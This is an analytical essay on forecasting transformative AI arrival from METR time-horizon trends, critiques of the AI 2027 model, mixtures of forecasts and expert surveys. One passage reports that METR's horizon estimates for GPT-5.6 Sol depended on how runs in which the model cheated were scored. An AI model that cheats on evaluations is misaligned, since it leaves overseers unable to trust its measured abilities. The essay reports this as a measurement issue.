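T = d × log₂(H* / H₀)

When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about one person's work-year, takes about 7 doublings, and going from 16 hours to 100,000 hours, or fifty work-years, takes 12.6. In January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Later estimates are closer to four months, and METR's original estimate was about seven months.

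| Doubling time | Wait for 2,000 hours | Wait for 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | 4.2 years |
| 207 days | 4.0 years | 7.1 years |

These waits start when METR measured the model, in early 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon would take 1.7 years to reach 2,000 hours and 3.4 years to reach 100,000. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, the trend reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2028, about the same date as when it starts from 16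 hours in early 2026 and doubles every four months.

The threshold is the hardest input to justify, because nobody knows what horizon on software tasks corresponds to a change in the world. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the two main forecasters behind AI 2027's timelines forecast, both estimated when AI could replace a company's best programmers. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half, both at 80% success. These thresholds are 6.3 doublings apart, or about two years at four months per doubling. For transformative AI, the forecaster must also add the time between automating software work and changing the whole economy.

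Forecasters also disagree about which past growth rate to extend. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind much of the recent progress. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

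Ajeya Cotra had to make the same choice in January 2026, when she forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 20% point at about 15 hours and her 80% point at about 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Seven weeks later she thought this was much too conservative. The work week that Faisal reported is at her 80% point.

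A forecaster shouldn't use the table's shortest and longest waits, 1.7 and 7.1 years, as an 80% interval, because each requires both inputs to be extreme at once. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the threshold is between 7 and 12.6 doublings away, and an 80% chance that a doubling takes between 89 and 207 days. If the two are independent and lognormal, the variances of their logarithms add. The median wait is then 3.5 years, with an 80% interval of 2.1 to 5.8 years. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the doubling time. The interval would widen to 1.7 to 7.1 years only if a high threshold always came with slow growth.

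### How measurement error moves the date

METR runs an AI agent six times on each task and compares its success rate with the time that skilled contractors needed. It then fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI can work alone for 16 hours.

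If the measured horizon is wrong by some factor, every forecast date moves by the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. Errors can be large when a model solves nearly all the tasks, because there are few failures to show where its limit is. Even after adding tasks in January, METR (2026) had relatively few that the latest models could not do. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths it considered most relevant, so one or two extra successes could raise the horizon noticeably. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

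Some of the uncertainty comes from how METR scores the results. Its June 2026 time horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. The horizon also depends on the required success rate. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success, a quarter of the 50% figure. METR's human completion times are probably too long, because its contractors didn't know the projects they were working on. Naam reports an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster.

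| Source of uncertainty | Size of the gap | Shift in the date at four months a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 | factor of 12 | 15 months |
| Scoring of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | factor of 24 or more | 18 months or more |
| 50% or 80% success, Claude Mythos Preview | factor of 4 | 8 months |
| Contractors or experts in the field | factor of up to 10 | up to 13 months |

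An 18-month gap is serious for a threshold two years away, but measurement error matters less for more distant ones. Adding a measurement error as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 to the earlier calculation widens the interval only from 2.1–5.8 years to about 2.0–5.9.

Each doubling of the time a task takes humans may also not make it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some past growth in time horizons may have come from crossing this easy stretch. Tasks of 2,000 hours are far beyond the measured range, and there could be another easy stretch, or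 an unusually hard one, before AI reaches them.

### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The formula for the wait assumes that every doubling takes equally long. In the simpler of their two models, Lifland and Jurkovic gave about 40% of the weight to this "exponential" version and about 40% to a "superexponential" version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models, much of it about the superexponential curve.

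With the model's central values, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, then 3.65, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The total doubling time never exceeds 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 regardless of the starting horizon or the threshold. Going from 15 minutes to ten work-years takes 16.3 doublings, or about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would take 52 doublings but only eight months longer. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the same change would add more than 13 years. The choice of curve almost determined the date, yet the original simulation treated the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as certain.

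Titotal found little support for that choice. The forecasters had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks, which titotal doubted. They had also cited recent fast growth, but many other curves fit that growth too. Titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

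The model had a separate term for AI speeding up AI research, so even its "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran this term backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress by 3% to 30%. The second model, which the forecasters preferred, was supposed to begin with a curve fitted to scores on a research engineering benchmark. Titotal found that the code didn't use the curve, because the forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would master the benchmark. Lifland said the curve had informed those dates.

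Lifland replied on behalf of himself and Daniel Kokotajlo. They accepted several mistakes and communication problems, promised corrections and paid titotal $500, but they did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that it wouldn't move their median significantly, then added that it might. They also challenged others to produce a better forecast. Titotal had declined to offer another model and recommended plans that would work across very different timelines, and one commenter asked what model people should base their decisions on. Another thought the forecast was good enough to show that nobody should dismiss 2027, but far too weak to justify reorganizing large parts of the economy around it.

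Titotal's critique ended with six curves, each defensible from the same data. They reached the forecasters' thresholds anywhere from less than a year later to never. The two fastest reached Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half by mid-2026. The reported figure in November 2026 was about a week, so both were wrong. This supports titotal's doubts about the steepest curves, but it does not refute the claim that 2027 was a serious possibility, because that claim never depended on the steepest curve being right.

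The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has changed its inputs several times. In mid-2025 Lifland added uncertainty about how much shorter each doubling is than the last, and rebuilt the part of the model that covers AI speeding up research. His median for a superhuman coder moved about two years later, to 2030. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 used a median threshold of 125 years for automating coding, 3.6 doublings above Lifland's earlier threshold of ten years. In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

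At a fixed doubling time of four months, the higher threshold adds about 15 months to the median. The group's later decision to leave out non-technical delays makes the median earlier without any new evidence about AI. Readers who compare medians from different editions therefore can't attribute the whole difference to new evidence about AI progress.

### What the trend leaves out

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't take their model's interval as their final forecast, and neither does Thomas Kwa. His simpler model, which METR published in February 2026, predicts that AI will automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. When a reader called the model implausibly confident that this would happen before 2040, Kwa agreed that his overall view was more uncertain. A model's interval covers the uncertainty in its inputs, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that it measures the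 right thing.

METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR warns that AI does worse on messier work, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. That goes too far if the bias is constant, because even if every human time were three times too long, the dates would shift by only about six months and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the bias grew as tasks got longer.

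METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI found a similar weakness in office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

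Naam tried to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derived from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer. If those ratios stay constant, they add a little over five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, in which case the delay could be much longer.

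OpenAI's own figures show how much this depends on the success rate. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. A forecaster can put METR's kind of curve through each pair of numbers, using about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

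| | March | October | Doubling time | Further wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 20 years |

The four-year and 20-year waits come from the same four percentages. The 20-year wait is weaker evidence because it requires guessing at success on tasks much shorter than those in the data. Researchers may also have assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, and some tasks may have been impossible. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, that would lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. Still, a forecaster whose threshold requires reliable work has reason to place the upper end of the interval well beyond what the benchmark trend gives.

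Limits on computing power would also affect the upper end more than the lower. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for two years and then, because companies can't keep expanding their data centres so quickly, only once a year. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, the time needed to reach 2,000 hours rises from 2.3 years to about 3, while the time needed to reach 100,000 hours rises from 4.2 years to 8.6.

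Other omissions could bring the date closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reported that METR's overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If doublings that now take four months came 1.9 times as fast, the wait from 16 hours to 2,000 would fall from 28 months to 15.

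A forecaster should be careful with that calculation. Some of the acceleration is already part of the recent trend in horizons, so applying the full factor would count that part twice. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

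Unreleased models are a simpler reason to move the lower end of the interval earlier. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October 2026. If a company's internal models are six months ahead of the public models METR measures, every forecast date for what AI can do inside that company moves six months earlier.

### Putting weight outside the model

The forecaster can represent the chance that the trend model is wrong with a mixture. Suppose its 80% interval is 2 to 7 years, a little wider than the one calculated earlier, with a median of 3.7. The forecaster gives some weight to Laplace's rule, the starting distribution that assumes only 70 years without success. The results below treat the trend model's threshold as the event:

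| Weight on the trend model | Weight on Laplace's rule | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.7 years | 2 to 7 years |
| 90% | 10% | 4.0 years | 2.0 to 11 years |
| 80% | 20% | 4.3 years | 2.1 to 71 years |
| 60% | 40% | 5.5 years | 2.2 to 213 years |

Giving Laplace's rule 40% of the weight moves the lower end of the interval by about two months and the upper end by two centuries. The trend model puts nearly all its probability within 15 years, which contributes 60 percentage points to the mixture. The other 30 points needed to reach 90% must come from Laplace's rule. That is three-quarters of its 40% weight, and the rule takes 213 years to reach 75%. At the lower end, Laplace's rule gives only a 3% chance within 2.2 years, so almost all of the first 10% still comes from the trend model.

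The large jump in the table comes between weights of 10% and 20%. Once the forecaster thinks there is more than about a 10% chance that the trend model is wrong, the upper end depends mostly on what they expect if it is wrong. Someone who writes "2 to 213 years" therefore has to defend using Laplace's rule as well as the weight. If they count research effort instead of years and expect total effort to keep doubling every decade, the same 40% weight gives an interval of about 1.9 to 20 years.

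Laplace's rule also represents sudden acceleration poorly. To include it, the forecaster could move 15 percentage points of the 40% to a fast scenario with an 80% interval of six months to two years. The combined interval becomes about 1.2 to 107 years, with a median of 4 years. The lower end was about two years without the fast scenario, and moving it a year earlier is a large change for anyone who has to prepare, so the forecaster needs evidence that justifies the 15 points.

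### Using a model to set bounds

Karnofsky has defended a looser way to use models that omit important causes. In 2021 he relied on Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which also extended trends, but in computing power. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could afford it. Her most demanding version assumed that training would take as many computations as all animals performed during evolution.

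In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method. The method assumes that computing power is the only major obstacle and that companies will train AI by brute-force trial and error, and he thought both assumptions were probably wrong. Transformative AI could take much longer if some tasks lack suitable training data, or arrive much sooner if someone finds a better algorithm. Unlike climate models, which are meant to include every major factor that affects temperature, the method leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter. He concluded that it can't identify the most likely year.

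He still thought it could limit which probabilities were reasonable. By 2060, companies would be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve other problems. He would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived. He would usually translate that into 60% to 65%, but he lowered it to 50% because he accepted a significant burden of proof. For each date he also gave the range within which he could sympathize with another person's estimate:

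| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability in 2021 | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | two-thirds | one-third to 90% |

These bounds are Karnofsky's judgment of what was reasonable, and the model doesn't prove them. His argument for 2060 depends on large amounts of computing power making the other obstacles easier to solve. The bounds also need updating. He capped the chance for 2036 at 50% partly because, at the time, every argument for such an early date required several uncertain things to go right. Five years of progress since then give forecasters reason to reconsider that cap.

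The same approach works for the time-horizon model. In the mixture with Laplace's rule, the chance that AI crosses the threshold within ten years is 89% if the forecaster gives the trend model 90% of the weight, and 64% if they give it 60%. Lowering the weight from 90% to 60% also moves the upper end of the 80% interval from 11 years to 213. A forecaster who doesn't know how far to trust the trend can therefore defend a 64% to 89% chance within ten years more easily than any single upper end.

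## Using disagreement among forecasters

Forecasters who study the same trends can predict dates decades apart. After building an interval from a starting distribution and a trend model, a forecaster has to decide whether other people's forecasts justify widening it.

### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that because experts still disagree, everyone should have broad timelines, not short or long ones. He says anyone with a narrow range has to give very little chance to some of their epistemic peers (people about as well informed and as good at weighing evidence) seeing the question more clearly than they do, "when that actually happens half the time". Ord adds that the experts come from different fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.

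In early 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that AI resembling a country of geniuses in a data centre would almost certainly exist by 2030. Erdil's median is 2045. The two were not forecasting identical events, but Amodei could hardly be almost certain of his date without also being almost certain that Erdil was badly wrong.

Ord also argues that many experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for early dates, gives a 10% chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within a year and a 10% chance that this will take more than 25 years. A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's essay noted that his 80% interval for superintelligence is even wider, from 2027 to 2195.

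Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. He gives it about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, and told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. The lower end of his interval is a quarter of the median wait, as in the running example, but the upper end is more than eight times the median wait, compared with four times in the example.

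### How much weight a peer should get

Suppose an early forecaster has an 80% interval of 2 to 8 years and a late forecaster has one of 10 to 40 years. Both distributions are lognormal, with medians of 4 and 20 years. The early forecaster can take the late one's view into account by giving it some weight in a mixture:

| Weight on the late forecaster | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 years | 2 to 8 years |
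| 10% | 4.3 years | 2.1 to 12 years |
| 25% | 5 years | 2.2 to 23 years |
| 50% | 8.9 years | 2.5 to 31.5 years |

Ord's conclusion doesn't require the two forecasters to be exact equals. To keep the upper end within ten years, the early forecaster would have to give the late one less than about 6% of the weight. That is hard to justify when the late forecaster is well informed and has studied the same question.

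But the disagreement widens the early forecaster's interval only at the late end, and the early end moves slightly later. The same happens if the forecaster in the running example, whose interval is 2 to 32 years, treats Ord as an equal peer. The mixture of their two distributions has a median of about 10 years and an interval of about 2.4 to 59. A forecaster needs peers on both sides to have a reason to widen both ends. One commenter on Forethought's essay gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. Deferring to other people made this commenter's distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raised the probability of very early dates.

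### Shared sources and better evidence

Ten forecasts may contain much less evidence than ten independent ones. If the errors of n forecasters all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging their estimates reduces the error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters. A correlation that high is plausible when most of the ten extend METR's trend and read each other's posts. Publishing forecasts after deferring to others makes the problem worse, because readers may count the same opinion several times. The commenter who expected early automation tried to avoid "deference cascades" by usually stating probabilities close to the view they held before deferring.

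Disagreement is more informative when forecasters share sources, though agreement is less reassuring. If the early and late forecasters had independent errors of the size their intervals imply, their medians would differ by a factor of five or more only about 3.5% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, this would happen 0.3% of the time. So at least one of them is probably too confident, unless they are forecasting different events. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists both dismissing dissenting experts and using the same words for very different things as common mistakes.

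Two forecasters can be peers on one part of the question but not on another. An employee who has used an AI company's unreleased models knows more than an outsider about what AI can already do. The outsider should largely defer on that, but has no similar reason to defer on how quickly hospitals or factories will change. Similarly, a forecaster who finds an arithmetic mistake in a colleague's model can give the colleague's forecast less weight without claiming to be cleverer. The fact that the colleague reached a different date doesn't justify a low weight, because the date is the point in dispute.

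Ord's argument is most convincing once people have exchanged their evidence and still disagree. Some of the disagreement he describes has shrunk. Kokotajlo has moved his dates later since 2023 and Erdil has moved his earlier, as one would expect if each had been partly right. But people can also react to the same news in opposite ways. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that goes up to 10. The second time, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

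The results also depend on whose forecasts are counted. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 study in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2061, while the median non-expert, drawn from readers of a news article about AI, gave it a 50% chance by 2039. In GovAI's own survey of Americans, the 50% point was 2026. But the public sometimes gives later dates than experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the public's median was 2037, the experts' 2030 and the superforecasters' 2028. A forecaster who consults only people who write about AI timelines is also choosing whom to count, perhaps without noticing.

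### How the method of combining sets the width

Even when people agree on whom to include and give everyone equal weight, they can get very different intervals from the same forecasts, depending on how they average them. Averaging the early and late forecasters' quantiles on a logarithmic scale gives an interval from √(2 × 10), or about 4.5 years, to √(8 × 40), or about 18 years. Averaging the probabilities they give to each date, as in the equal mixture in the table above, gives an interval of about 2.5 to 31.5 years. Both methods give a median of 8.9 years.

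The difference comes from how each method treats disagreement. Let μᵢ be the mean of the logarithm of the waiting time in one person's forecast, and σᵢ its standard deviation. When the probabilities are averaged with equal weights, the variance of the logarithm is

average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term is the spread within each forecast, and the second is the spread between forecasts. Here they are 0.29 and 0.65, so disagreement accounts for about 69% of the total. Averaging the quantiles of lognormal forecasts on a logarithmic scale leaves out the second term. The upper end of each forecaster's interval is four times the lower end, so the same is true of the averaged interval, and it would still be true if the late forecaster's median were 2,000 years.

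Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree:

| Reason for the disagreement | Chance of arrival between 4.5 and 18 years | Chance of arrival between 2.5 and 31.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster has the right distribution, and it is equally likely to be either | 42% | 80% |
| Both have independent errors of the size their intervals imply | 93% | 99.9% |

Averaging probabilities is appropriate when forecasters disagree about how the world works. The early forecaster might think current methods lead straight to transformative AI, while the late one thinks researchers still need a breakthrough. If one of them is right, arrival halfway between their dates is fairly unlikely. The early forecaster puts a 21% chance on a wait of 6 to 13 years and the late one puts 20% on it, but averaging their quantiles gives about 53%, which neither would accept.

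Averaging quantiles makes more sense when people are estimating the same quantity with some random error, such as the number of research hours a project still needs. Their errors partly cancel, so a mixture is far too wide. If the errors are fully independent and there is little other information about the date, even averaging quantiles gives too wide an interval. Bayes' rule then requires multiplying the two densities, which gives an interval of about 5.5 to 15 years. So two conflicting forecasts can justify an interval with a smaller ratio between its ends than either forecaster's own, but only if they rest on separate evidence, which AI timeline forecasts rarely do.

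The result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale. Averaging the same quantiles in plain years gives 6 to 24 years, with a median of 12. The method fails when someone gives "never" more than a 10% chance, because that person has no 90% date to average. Averaging probabilities avoids both problems, but a small minority can then set the upper end. If nine forecasters give 2 to 8 years and a tenth gives 100 to 400, averaging probabilities gives about 2 to 33 years, while averaging quantiles gives about 3 to 12. Taking the median of the ten answers at each end would give 2 to 8, and the tenth forecast would have no effect.

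For arrival dates, averaging probabilities is usually the better default, because the big disagreements are about which view of AI progress is right. Ord also leans this way, writing that one could "do a lot worse" than a mixture of the forecasts Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil made in 2023 of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

Kokotajlo's current forecast has a median of 4 years and an interval of 1 to 25. Erdil's median of 20 years and 30% chance within ten imply an interval of about 4 to 109 years if his distribution is lognormal. If we ignore differences in their definitions and forecast dates, an equal mixture of the two forecasts has a median of about 9 years and an interval of about 1.5 to 68. Disagreement between the two men accounts for only about a quarter of the mixture's variance on the logarithmic scale. The rest comes from each man's uncertainty about his own forecast.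 At least for these two experts, Ord's observation that experts have broad distributions therefore supports a broad range more than his argument about peers does.

### What the researcher surveys can support

The largest collection of forecasts comes from the survey by Grace and colleagues, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio, the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the first survey, then 2059, 2047 and 2042. AI Impacts published the newest results in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024, so their forecasts don't account for progress since then.

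Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves the newest date to 2098, so the question's wording has a much larger effect than those eight years of progress. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi suggested that respondents might expect people to bar AI from at least one job. Expecting that would be reasonable, but it shouldn't affect their answers, because AI Impacts defines full automation of labour by whether machines *could be built* to do each job.

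A forecaster should use the date given for the question closest to their own event and treat the other date as a warning about how weakly respondents are committed to their dates. Averaging the waiting times on a logarithmic scale gives about 2060, and averaging the years gives 2070, but neither date answers a question that respondents were asked.

AI Impacts deliberately keeps several versions of some questions. According to its *FAQ*, the organisers randomly assign respondents either to name a year for a given probability or to give a probability for a given year. Differences between the people in the two groups are therefore very unlikely to explain the twofold gap between the groups' median waits in 2023.

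The newest survey was sent to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%, of which 1,580 were analysed. If half of the people who answer a survey hold some opinion and 90% of those invited don't answer, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Several facts suggest that the actual bias is much smaller. The invitation to the 2023 survey mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and participants were paid. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them, so AI safety researchers can't have made up much of the sample.

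Most of the biases that the organisers found or suspected probably make the survey dates too late. In 2023, people who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. If they also expect earlier dates, a more representative sample would have an earlier median, though nobody knows by how much.

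Katja Grace, who leads the survey, calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She still thinks they are useful, because governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than one official's unstated guess. Her view supports giving the survey some weight in a mixture, but not using its median as the centre of a narrow interval.

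The survey also records both disagreement among respondents and each respondent's own uncertainty. AI Impacts reported that individuals disagreed a lot, and each gave several points of a distribution, so an analyst can separate the two. According to *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, anyone can use Adamczewski's code to run their own analysis, which makes this easier. The Cybernews survey that Playtech covered is less informative because each of its 103 respondents chose a single answer. About two-thirds said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, but a respondent who chose "three to five years" might be nearly certain of it or might only think it slightly more likely than the alternatives.

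### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel has the opposite limitation. The experts' conditional dates for AGI, 2039 for a 25% chance and 2065 for 75%, are medians across the panel, so they show how unsure a typical expert is. These medians could be the same whether the experts nearly agreed or differed by half a century. A forecaster who takes 2039 to 2065 as the range of expert opinion has mistaken a typical expert's uncertainty for disagreement among experts.

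The panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2047, only three years earlier than the experts. The two groups were further apart in a 2022 forecasting tournament. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2060 for superforecasters, with a 90% interval of 2035 to 2120, and 2046 for experts, with an interval of 2029 to 2097. The 14-year gap between the medians was still small compared with the 85- and 68-year intervals. Including both groups instead of one would have changed the centre of a forecast more than its width.

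The 2026 question asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, so the answers may also understate how much panelists disagree about AI itself. A panelist who expects to be in the minority should forecast the majority's judgement instead of their own. But a commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that researchers often ask people what others think, because respondents may be more honest when they don't have to state an unpopular view as their own.

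The panel's forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. A forecaster who adds it to a mixture must also adjust for this condition, which lowers the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%. An equal mixture of the adjusted forecast and the running example gives a 62% chance by 2050 and 89% by 2100, which moves the upper end of the example's interval from 2058 to after 2100. Without the adjustment, the mixture's chance by 2050 is only slightly higher, at 67%, but the upper end of the interval falls around the 2070s.

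## What evidence justifies a narrower interval

Giving weight to people who disagree usually widens an interval. A forecaster who still wants a narrow one needs evidence against the dates it leaves out. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI risk and expects AGI late, has repeatedly asked people who expect it early what evidence they have against later dates.

### Benson-Tilsen's challenge

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025, Benson-Tilsen put the question to Abram Demski, who had given a 50% to 60% chance that AI able to do almost anything better than humans would arrive by about 2030. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate was around 1%. He said he would also have disagreed with 15%, but would have found it less strange. He couldn't understand how anyone could look at the AI of 2025 and see better than even odds of such AI within five years.

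His own forecast was very broad. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years of 2023 and a 40% to 45% chance in the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He reasoned that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that nobody has shown researchers already have most of them. Until someone does, he thinks forecasters should stay close to a broad prior.

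In a later exchange of comments, Benson-Tilsen gave the example of a forecaster who once put an 80% chance on AGI being more than 15 years away, and five years later puts a 50% chance on it being less than 10 years away. Both statements are about the same date. He pointed out that at least 60 percentage points of the original probability must have been eliminated, and asked what had eliminated them.

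The forecaster started with 20 points on early dates and 80 on late ones. If the new evidence fits the early dates perfectly, they keep all 20 points, and the late dates must lose three-quarters of theirs to make the odds even. But moving from odds of 1 to 4 to even odds takes a Bayes factor of only 4. The factor is a little higher if some of the 20 points were on the five years that have already passed. With 5 points there, the odds start at 15 to 80, and the forecaster needs a factor of 5.3.

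A factor of 4 isn't much. One observation would do, if people who expected AGI soon had been sure of it and people who expected it late had given it a 1 in 4 chance. So would two independent observations with a factor of 2 each. Demski's numbers required more, and how much more depended on the start:

| Starting chance by 2030, as of 2025 | To reach 30% | To reach 50% | To reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
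| 6.7% (Laplace's rule) | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| 1% (Benson-Tilsen) | 42 | 99 | 149 |

These factors move a forecast earlier without necessarily narrowing it. In the running example, with its median of 8 years and interval of 2 to 32, the probability that AI arrives in 4 to 16 years is 48%. To raise that to 80%, the forecaster needs evidence that is 4.4 times as likely if AI arrives in that window as if it arrives outside it. Fast progress makes late dates less likely, but it also makes arrival within the next four years more likely. The forecaster therefore also needs evidence against the early dates, such as a list of the remaining work and a reason to think it will take years. Benson-Tilsen compared this with predicting when someone will build the first bridge. Knowing that people are trying helps, but a narrow range requires knowing what a bridge takes and how much of that nobody has worked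 out yet. For a forecast of "a few years", he would want to have seen the core elements working.

### The range of tasks

The most common answer to his question is that AI now does many things that people once thought required general intelligence. Demski began by placing GPT-1 (2018) at roughly the writing level of an elementary school pupil, GPT-3 (2020) at high school level, GPT-4 (2023) at undergraduate level and Claude 3 Opus (2024) at graduate level. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that these systems learned from text that humans wrote, so one would expect them to stop at human level. Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it, but pointed out that companies had since begun training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models are limited by what people can test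 rather than by what people have written.

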